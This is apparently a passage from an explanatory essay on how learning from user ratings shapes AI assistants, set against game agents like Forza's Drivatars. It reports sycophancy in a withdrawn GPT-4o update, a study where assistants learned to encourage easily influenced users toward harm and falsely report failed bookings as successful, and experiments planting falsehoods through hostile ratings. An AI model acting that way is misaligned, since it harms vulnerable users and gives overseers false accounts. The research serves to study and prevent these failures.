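OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains an updated model. It takes a model that can already predict text and first trains it to imitate good replies written by people or by other models. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In simplified notation, a reply's total reward is

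R = Σₖ wₖ rₖ

where rₖ is its score on signal k and the weight wₖ sets how much that signal counts. Users supply the ratings, but the company decides how much they matter.

Users don't rate the replies a model writes during training, so the company needs a reward model, which predicts from past ratings how people would rate a new reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta built for its Meta AI chatbot. Users put a heart on about one reply in a thousand. The team collected a million past replies, chosen so that 10% had hearts, and trained a model to predict from the conversation whether a reply would get a heart.

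The team then used this prediction as a reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety based on the judgments of paid annotators. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one, while a penalty kept it from drifting too far from its original behavior. Meta tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
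|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain raised the share of replies that received a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 280 more hearts per million prompts. Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. But people who already like the chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back, so this correlation doesn't show that replies that earn hearts cause people to return.

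The assistant clearly learned the wrong lesson from goodbyes. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in one example it answered gibberish with one farewell after another. This resembles the late slap in Black & White, because users were probably grateful for the whole conversation but gave the heart to its last message.

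Han and colleagues also report that the reward model predicted hearts very well across ten versions of the chatbot but was bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward instead.

Since so few people press a rating button, some researchers look for feedback in what users type next. *WildReward* (2026) sorts follow-up messages by how satisfied the user seems and uses about 186,000 examples to train a reward model. Here too, users often respond badly when a model is right to refuse. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained on the content of users' reactions as well as whether they were positive. This helped on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

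### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT‑4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had wanted to make the assistant's personality feel more intuitive. In a second explanation on 2 May, it said the assistant had begun validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

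On Sunday night OpenAI removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. This steered the assistant without changing what it had learned. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which undid that learning and took about 24 hours.

In the first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the second, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the assistant's memory of each user, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

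Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but changes can favor flattery in combination even if none does so alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and that two changes each shift the balance by 0.15 toward the flattering reply. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores 0.05 higher. With both, the flattering reply scores 0.10 higher.

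OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its standard tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

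The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up ratings, users' choices between two replies, and how much people use the assistant. An update trained partly to win users' approval should do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not the approval is deserved. The testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they judged the replies against what the company wanted the assistant to be.

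OpenAI promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to stop a release, even when the metrics look good. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would announce even small updates and give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it collects. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-up ratings.

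The company had the training records and was admitting a mistake, so its account deserves some trust. But it called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Neither post compares the update with a version trained without the new ratings signal, which would be needed to measure how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

### How much do people prefer to be agreed with?

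If ratings teach assistants to flatter, people should prefer replies that flatter them, especially when they are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, tested for this preference in three sets of human judgments. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on replies from different models. Anthropic's HH-RLHF used crowdworkers, and Community Alignment used raters from five countries. An AI grader, which had matched human labels on about 92% of test items, scored how far each reply agreed with the user. The table compares the replies people preferred with those they rejected.

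| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

On average, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. But the collections differed sharply on moral and personal claims that the grader judged invalid. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than the rejected reply was, while in Community Alignment it was 2 points less often. Arena's voters are probably the most like people who press a thumbs-up button, so this result supports OpenAI's explanation more than the averages do.

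Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Excluding ties, users preferred the more agreeable reply in about 59% of the Arena comparisons. Suppose a reward model learns from this to score flattering replies a little higher whatever the question, and 30% of an assistant's replies are flattering. If the assistant writes four drafts and trains on the best-scoring one, a flattering draft wins whenever at least one of the four is flattering, or in 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of cases. If the assistant then flatters that often, the share in the next round is 1 − 0.24⁴ ≈ 99.7%. Other reward signals normally hold this back, and OpenAI believes it had weakened them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the collections, so they could not observe how strongly training would amplify the preference.

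The team also tested two other possible sources of sycophancy. One was the written criteria that companies often have a language model use to grade another model's replies, since criteria for a virtue can accidentally reward flattery. When asked to write criteria for "supportiveness", with no mention of sycophancy, a model produced criteria that rewarded replies validating users' views and penalized replies challenging them. The team trained a small model on such criteria for each of 20 virtues, and on criteria that favored the opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when trained on criteria favoring the virtues and 36.9% when trained on the opposite criteria. The team had picked virtues likely to have this effect, and with randomly chosen virtues the effect went in both directions.

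The other source was personalization. The team took 14 existing models and placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models' settings did not change, so the profile affected their answers without training them. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. The profiles described invented people, so the size of the effect among real users is unknown.

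Some sycophancy may come from an even earlier stage of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found it in models trained only to predict text, though another researcher could not reproduce this with OpenAI's models. If ordinary writing teaches a model to agree with people, the assistant has copied some of its flattery from that writing.

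### Learning which users to mislead

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a company trains an assistant on ratings that people give for bad reasons (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Another language model simulated the users, writing their messages and rating the replies. The researchers alternated between training the assistant on these ratings and having it talk to the simulated users.

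The assistant learned seriously harmful behavior within a few rounds. In one scenario, users said they wanted to do something dangerous, such as returning to drug use, and rated the assistant well if it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, it had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, developed the same kinds of behavior.

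Not everyone would realistically reward such replies, so the researchers reduced the share of easily influenced users in the first scenario. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to give it to them and to give everyone else sensible advice. The background information supplied with each conversation suggested that some users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that others made their own decisions. The effect persisted when this information did not describe the easily influenced users as gullible.

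The assistant learned to sort its users, though nobody had told it to. A rating rewards a reply in a particular context, so training makes encouragement more likely for users whose backgrounds resemble those of people who approved of it. Suppose honest advice earns a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of easily influenced ones, while encouragement earns it from 10% and 90%. The assistant would then get the most approval by giving honest advice to ordinary users and encouragement to easily influenced ones.

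| Assistant's behavior | Ordinary users (98%) | Easily influenced users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the easily influenced | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Misleading the few easily influenced users raises overall approval by 1.2 points, so a company that looked only at the average would see a small improvement. An employee who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with such a user.

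The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety training examples into the data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but they improved the assistant's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. The tests were already unreliable. When 2% of users were easily influenced, training had no effect on the scores, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

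Another safeguard used a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but sometimes one bad behavior replaced another. In the booking scenario, the assistant stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and began steering users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Filtering also left borderline conversations in the data, and in some scenarios the assistant learned clearly harmful behavior from those alone.

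The lies about bookings depended on users approving of something they could not check. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users while in use, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and including confirmed outcomes where they exist. Under that rule, a happy reply to "your flight is booked" would not count until a ticket existed. The rule would not help with the user who wanted encouragement, because that user saw exactly what the assistant had said and liked it.

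No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of users rate replies this way. Meta's trial, which used hearts from real users, produced milder changes, mostly a more cheerful tone and too many goodbyes. But the trial also rewarded safety, and it mainly measured averages, which would barely change if one user in fifty were harmed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where people are perhaps most likely to depend on a chatbot.

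### Separating trolls from helpful users

Some people give false feedback on purpose. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Meta, examined how to learn from users when some are trolls. The researchers used labels supplied by users to train a program to recognize offensive messages. When all the users labeled honestly, the program misclassified 4% of test messages. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, it misclassified 31%.

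To find false labels, the researchers trained the program on part of the data and compared its predictions with users' labels in the rest. They treated a label as suspicious if it differed from the prediction. They could then discard the suspicious labels, everything from users with too many of them, or both. The last row of the table shows the result of removing the trolls' bad data perfectly, which is possible only in an experiment. "Gaslighters" are trolls who send only offensive messages that are hard to recognize and always label them safe.

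| Data used for training | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with gaslighters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 31% | 21% |
| Without suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Without suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Without either | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helps because one odd label may be an honest mistake, but several usually are not. Suppose the program disagrees with 10% of a helpful user's labels and 74% of a troll's. Discarding every label it disagrees with would lose a tenth of the good data. If each person has labeled ten messages and the researchers instead reject anyone with five or more such labels, they would lose about one helpful user in 600 and catch almost 98% of the trolls. The real program had only about 200 messages to learn from and was much less accurate, so the researchers accepted some trolls and rejected some helpful users.

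These methods failed against gaslighters. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because nobody in the data had labeled such messages correctly. A filter built from users' labels can't detect these messages unless some users have labeled them correctly.

The team also tried the idea on messages people had sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Reviewers judged 31% of the messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. A method that considered the sender's other messages was better at finding the bad ones than one that judged each message alone.

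Methods like these would do little against sycophancy. Users who give flattering replies a thumbs-up are usually sincere, and if many do so, their ratings will agree. A filter that looks for unusual raters might even discard the few who objected to the flattery.

### Planting a claim through ratings

Instead of spoiling the data in general, a hostile user may try to make an assistant repeat a particular falsehood. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and IBM, tested whether a user could do this using only prompts and ratings. The user cannot add text to the training data directly, but can lead the model to state the false claim in some of its replies, then rate those replies up and the others down. If the company trains on these ratings, the model may repeat the claim to other users.

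The researchers simulated this with small open models, mixing hostile ratings with ordinary ones. In one test, they tried to make a model treat an invented animal as real. With 200 hostile examples among 2,000, the model chose the false description in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In another, they planted false financial news. After training with 100 hostile examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the falsehood 73% of the time, up from 34%. The number of hostile examples mattered more than their share of the data, and the model's general knowledge scores barely changed.

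Results were much weaker on open-ended questions about the planted subject, which the model mostly answered as it had before the training. The researchers got false answers in 16% of replies only after making half of a set of 10,000 examples hostile. It was easier to strengthen a bad habit the model already had to some degree. After training on 200 hostile examples, it wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. It probably takes less training to make a model choose an insecure method it has seen many times than to make it describe an animal that does not exist.

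These results do not show that anyone could do this to a commercial assistant. Companies may discard or limit ratings in ways that Hillel and colleagues could not test, and the effect was much smaller with another common training method. But the experiments undermine the assumption that a few bad ratings have no effect among millions of good ones. As with Tay and one celebrity, a few hostile messages can dominate a subject that hardly anyone else mentions.

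Researchers also disagree about how many bad ratings an attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites several experiments that corrupted a model through its preference data, but also a proof that an attacker may have to add many false examples to mislead one. It considers an attacker who reverses some of the raters' choices between two replies, and proposes training methods that can withstand a limited number of reversals. Many earlier methods were designed for random rating mistakes, which are spread across subjects and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can concentrate the reversals on one subject.

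## The remedies compared, and which carry over to AI systems

A company worried about hostile ratings can discard the suspicious ones or choose a training method that still works with some of them included. Game studios can intervene at more points, because they usually control every step from the recording to the finished character. They can choose whose play the agent learns from, sort or weight the recordings, change how the agent learns, block certain actions during play, give players some control, or stop using player data. The table gives one case of each.

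| Where the remedy acts | Case | Cost | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data the agent learns from | AlphaStar: games by the top 22% of players | Keeps habits that strong players share | Further training on the best players' wins raised one win rate from 87% to 96%, which shows skill but not better manners |
| How the data is sorted or weighted | The Restaurant Game: discarding unusual games | Lost a quarter of the typical games too | The share of unusual games fell from 47% to 24% |
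| How the agent learns | Gran Turismo Sophy: penalties for collisions | Early versions were too timid or found loopholes | Two collision offenses at its first event, against one by the human drivers |
| Rules that block an action during play | Forza: strangers' Drivatars may not ram the player | Rough drivers get gentle copies | No published collision counts |
| Controls for players | Killer Instinct: players choose which matches to save | Takes effort, and players may save only their best matches | One player's account of one retrained Shadow |
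| Ending the use of player data | *Forza Motorsport* (2023) | Drivatars no longer drive like friends | Collisions continued, and Turn 10 traced them to cars changing lines |

The Restaurant Game and Sophy provide the best evidence on remedies, because their researchers published figures for misbehavior. But neither case shows that a remedy removed a habit a finished character had learned from players. Orkin and Roy measured how clean the recordings were, and Sophy had learned to ram from its reward rather than from players. No game studio seems to have removed the bad recordings, retrained the same character and published the difference. Williams and colleagues came closest to this by filtering the conversations of their simulated users.

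Players' complaints are a poor substitute for such a comparison. After the June 2026 patch for Forza Horizon 6, PlayGround.ru's *Прощай, легенда* reported that Bowie Knife99 had become less threatening, but that players were now complaining about another aggressive Drivatar, snakevenom. The patch notes mentioned neither Drivatar. If a general fault causes the ramming, players can shift their complaints from one Drivatar to another while the number of collisions stays the same.

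### What a filter does to one rammer in twenty

When one driver in twenty rams and each Drivatar copies its owner faithfully, 43% of races with eleven randomly drawn opponents contain at least one rammer. Suppose the studio builds a filter that removes 80% of the rammers and wrongly drops 10% of the clean drivers. Out of 1,000 drivers, 50 ram and 950 do not. The filter leaves 10 rammers and 855 clean drivers, so rammers now make up 10 ÷ 865, or about 1.2%. The chance of meeting at least one is

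1 − (855 ÷ 865)¹¹ ≈ 0.12

About 12% of races still contain a rammer, and a player who enters five races has a 47% chance of meeting one. The filter has also dropped 135 drivers, 95 of whom did nothing wrong. The table shows the effect of making the filter more lenient or stricter.

| Rammers removed | Clean drivers dropped | Races with a rammer | Share of dropped drivers who were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
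| None | None | 43% | – |
| 50% | 2% | 25% | 43% |
| 80% | 10% | 12% | 70% |
| 95% | 30% | 4% | 86% |

The lenient filter cuts the share of spoiled races by 18 percentage points and removes very few clean drivers' Drivatars. Going from the middle filter to the strict one cuts the share by only 8 more points and removes the Drivatars of another fifth of clean drivers. A player with twenty friends in the game would then find six or seven of them missing from the races.

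Building a filter even as good as the middle one is hard. The game can easily count how often a driver touches other cars, but that number is also high for drivers whom others keep hitting. Sony AI had the same problem with Sophy, which could detect contact but not who was to blame. The researchers considered training a program to assign blame from labeled examples of collisions, but they did not have enough examples. Turn 10's automatic referee could in principle have sorted the recordings by fault, but the studio had stopped training opponents on them by the time it had the referee.

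A studio could also delete the recorded rams and keep the drivers. If it removes 80% of the rams from everybody's recordings, nobody loses their Drivatar and the drivers who ram do it less often, but 43% of races still include one of them. A player who is rammed once a race instead of five times will enjoy the game more but may still complain.

### Cleaning against likeness

Removing a driver entirely doesn't affect the accuracy of the remaining copies, but removing parts of a driver's recordings makes that driver's copy less accurate. How much the lost accuracy matters depends on which habits make a person recognizable. Suppose your friend rams in 40% of corners and brakes late in 90%, while the average driver rams in 6% and brakes late in 30%. The studio could build your friend's Drivatar in several ways.

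| Drivatar | Rams | Brakes late |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 40% | 90% |
| Half your friend, half the average driver | 23% | 60% |
| Exact copy plus a rule against ramming | 0% | 90% |

Mixing in the average driver is a poor remedy because it leaves a lot of ramming and also weakens a harmless habit, late braking, by which you might recognize your friend. A rule against ramming does much better if you recognize your friend by the late braking. If you know your friend mainly for ramming you, any effective remedy will destroy the likeness. That may be what happened to the nephew's copy in *Drivatar tech and behavior*, which seemed to have lost its sharp edges. Late braking can also cause ramming, because a driver who brakes late behind another car will often hit it. A careful studio would therefore have to make the copy brake earlier in traffic, which would lose some of the likeness too.

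A Drivatar's likeness to its driver has no value when the driver is a stranger, because players can't recognize somebody they have never met. Turn 10's rule against deliberate ramming suited this, since it restrained strangers' Drivatars and left friends' alone. The people who could recognize a driver therefore got the less censored version, including the ramming.

Racing games may not need accurate copies of players to have memorable opponents. The uncle in the forum thread preferred the older games, where he hunted down a driver called M. Rossi or cars named after the developers. He suggested that the studio write 40 to 60 personalities, each with its own driving style, so players would get to know them over a career. Windows Central's writer wished racing games had more opponents with personalities like Bowie Knife99's. A designer can write a driver like that and decide how rough it can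 be.

Fighting games have a better reason to leave the faults in. A ghost that didn't make its owner's usual mistakes would be of little use to a friend who wanted to practice beating that person. An assistant usually isn't meant to copy a particular person, so its developer can remove bad conduct without making it a less accurate copy. But a model that has seen no insults will probably be worse at recognizing one, for example when a user asks whether a colleague's message was meant to be rude.

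### Why ramming is easier to forbid than an insult

"Never hit a stranger on purpose" is an easy rule to write in a racing game because the program knows the position and speed of every car and whether its owner is on the player's list of friends. Turn 10 has not published its rule, but a simple version could use the time left before two cars touch:

t = d ÷ v

The time until two cars touch is t = d/v, where d is the gap between them and v is the speed at which it is closing. If a Drivatar runs 1.5 meters beside the player's car and drifts toward it at 2 meters per second, they will touch in 0.75 seconds. The program could block any steering command that brings t below one second when the other driver is a stranger.

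The rule only limits what the Drivatar itself may do, so applying it doesn't require judging anyone's intentions. Sony AI had a harder task because it had to penalize Sophy only for the collisions Sophy caused, which required a definition of blame. Its researchers consulted stewards, the officials who judge sportsmanship in esports races, and wrote rules by hand, but each rule had loopholes.

Even the easy rule does not prevent unplanned pile-ups, such as those at first corners in 2023, and it can make cars too passive. After Turn 10's 2025 fix taught Drivatars to drive side by side, a post in the forum thread *AI changes coming in Update 20* praised the change for race starts and tight tracks, but said the cars stayed in two rows too long and should fight for position. Another post complained that the cars' judgment was still untrustworthy.

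A conversation has no measurement comparable to the gap between two cars. The program has the words, but the harm depends on who reads them, what that person already believes and what they do next. "You can stop taking those tablets" is good advice about an expired painkiller but dangerous advice about heart medicine. "Your plan is excellent" is flattery only if the plan is bad, so a program enforcing a rule against flattery would have to judge the plan, which is what the user asked the assistant to do. The same insult can be an attack, a joke between friends, a quotation or a translation.

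Rules about the form of a text are easy to write. A chatbot can refuse to print anything that looks like a bank account number, which would have stopped some of Luda's leaks. It can also refuse to post whatever a user dictates, which would have stopped many of Tay's worst tweets. Such rules become unreliable when developers use them to judge meaning, as when AI Dungeon's filter blocked a sentence about an old laptop. Developers can instead have a second model judge each reply. Like the filter for rammers, that model will miss some bad behavior and flag some that is harmless, and users will look for its loopholes.

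### Studios that chose not to learn from players

Turn 10 gave up players' recordings partly to get faster opponents, since recordings of ordinary players were a poor source of speed. In a comparison it showed in 2023, the new drivers were 13 seconds faster around the Maple Valley track than those in Forza Motorsport 7, according to Gamer Matters and Wccftech. Esaki also said that the opponents would not keep learning to drive faster, so the studio could test the drivers that players would meet.

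Embark Studios made a similar choice in ARC Raiders, a shooter in which robots called ARC hunt the players. Many players came to believe that the robots were studying their habits and adapting. Embark denied it, and PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning* quotes the studio's explanation of the robots' behavior: "That's just the way we author them." The rumor persisted, and in April 2026 FRVR's *Embark says Arc Raiders’ robots don’t learn “on player data”* reported another denial from Martin Singh-Blom, who leads the studio's machine-learning research. FRVR suspected that pop-up surveys in the game had encouraged the belief.

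According to Insider Gaming, Embark recorded 100 billion events a day at the game's peak, about 30 terabytes, including players' positions and every bullet they fired. But Singh-Blom explained in 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI* that if the team trained only on real gameplay, a robot's behavior could break as soon as something in a level changed. The team therefore builds its own training situations and varies them at random, for example by moving objects around, so that the robot learns to cope with places it has not seen.

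Learning covers much less of the robots' behavior than players assumed. Reinforcement learning teaches legged robots to place their feet and keep their balance. Behavior trees determine where a robot goes and what it does there. If a box is in the way, the tree may send the robot forward, and the learned part determines whether it climbs over the box or walks around it. Flying drones move using conventional control programs, without learning.

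Players still influence the robots, because the developers watch clips of the game on TikTok and YouTube. At launch they saw streamers hiding in a tunnel that the Leaper, a jumping robot, could not get through, so they improved its perception and route-finding until it could. An earlier vision system measured the height of the ground on a grid above the robot, which worked outdoors but failed in buildings. When the team replaced it, enemies could suddenly follow players inside. To players, these changes look as if the robots had learned where people hide.

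At Embark, developers decide what the robots take from the players. A robot trained directly to copy successful players might have learned to sit in the tunnel, because that worked. The developers saw the same clips and made the tunnel unsafe.

This did not make the robots fully predictable. An Embark employee once filmed a Leaper inside a dome that the team had not known it could enter, and Singh-Blom remarked that with millions of players "one-in-a-million things happen all the time". The movement system was also expensive. Five to ten people worked on it for years, and Embark almost cut it several times. A method called adversarial motion priors finally made the animation good enough. In its usual form, the method rewards a character for moving like a chosen set of example clips. If Embark used it that way, its robots do imitate examples, but ones the studio picked.

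### What an assistant's developer can borrow

Choosing whose data to use carries over best. An assistant learns from whichever raters the company picks, and the choice matters a great deal, as the gap between Chatbot Arena's voters and Community Alignment's raters showed. StarCraft II players have ratings that measure their skill, but there is no such rating for good judgment in conversation, so a company has to decide whose judgment to trust before it can select raters. The company also needs permission to use the data it collects, as Scatter Lab learned.

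Filters carry over to AI systems, but with a weaker guarantee. Players can tolerate a rammer in 12% of races, and they even laughed about Bowie Knife99. The same filter is much less adequate when the remaining errors do more harm. Suppose one user in ten rewards an assistant for harmful encouragement, and the company's filter again removes 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. About 2.4% of the remaining users would still reward it. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, 2% was enough for the assistant to learn to identify such users and give them harmful encouragement.

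Sophy's small penalty for any contact is harder to apply to AI assistants. It worked because a racing driver loses little by avoiding contact altogether, especially after Sony AI had made the agents better at driving close to other cars. The equivalent for an assistant would be a penalty for agreeing with the user. But users are often right, and an assistant penalized every time it agreed with them would become contrary. The company has to reward accuracy instead, which requires knowing the correct answer.

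Embark's use of clips carries over to AI systems more easily. When a company finds a conversation that went wrong, it can write many varied situations that invite the same mistake and train or test the assistant on those instead of on the conversation itself. A person then decides what the assistant should learn, and one user's odd phrasing does not end up in the model. This takes more work than collecting thumbs-up ratings, and it covers only the faults that somebody has noticed.

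Player controls depend on the agent having a single owner. The creature in Black & White had one, but an assistant shaped by everyone's ratings does not. Such controls can still work for the parts of an assistant that belong to one user, such as its memory of that person. Even there, the user may judge badly, since the person most harmed by flattery may be the one who asks for more of it. Users also need to be able to see that a control has an effect. One player in *Is there any word on the Drivatar aggression setting?* wondered whether Forza's switch was a placebo.

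Turn 10 could stop using player data because a computer can measure its own success at racing by timing its laps. Assistants have something similar in mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer, so a company can train on those tasks without asking whether anyone liked the result. There is no comparable measure of how well an assistant comforts someone or tells them that their business plan will fail. A company that stopped training on ratings would still need people to show the assistant what a good answer looks like, and the underlying model would still have learned to write from human text.
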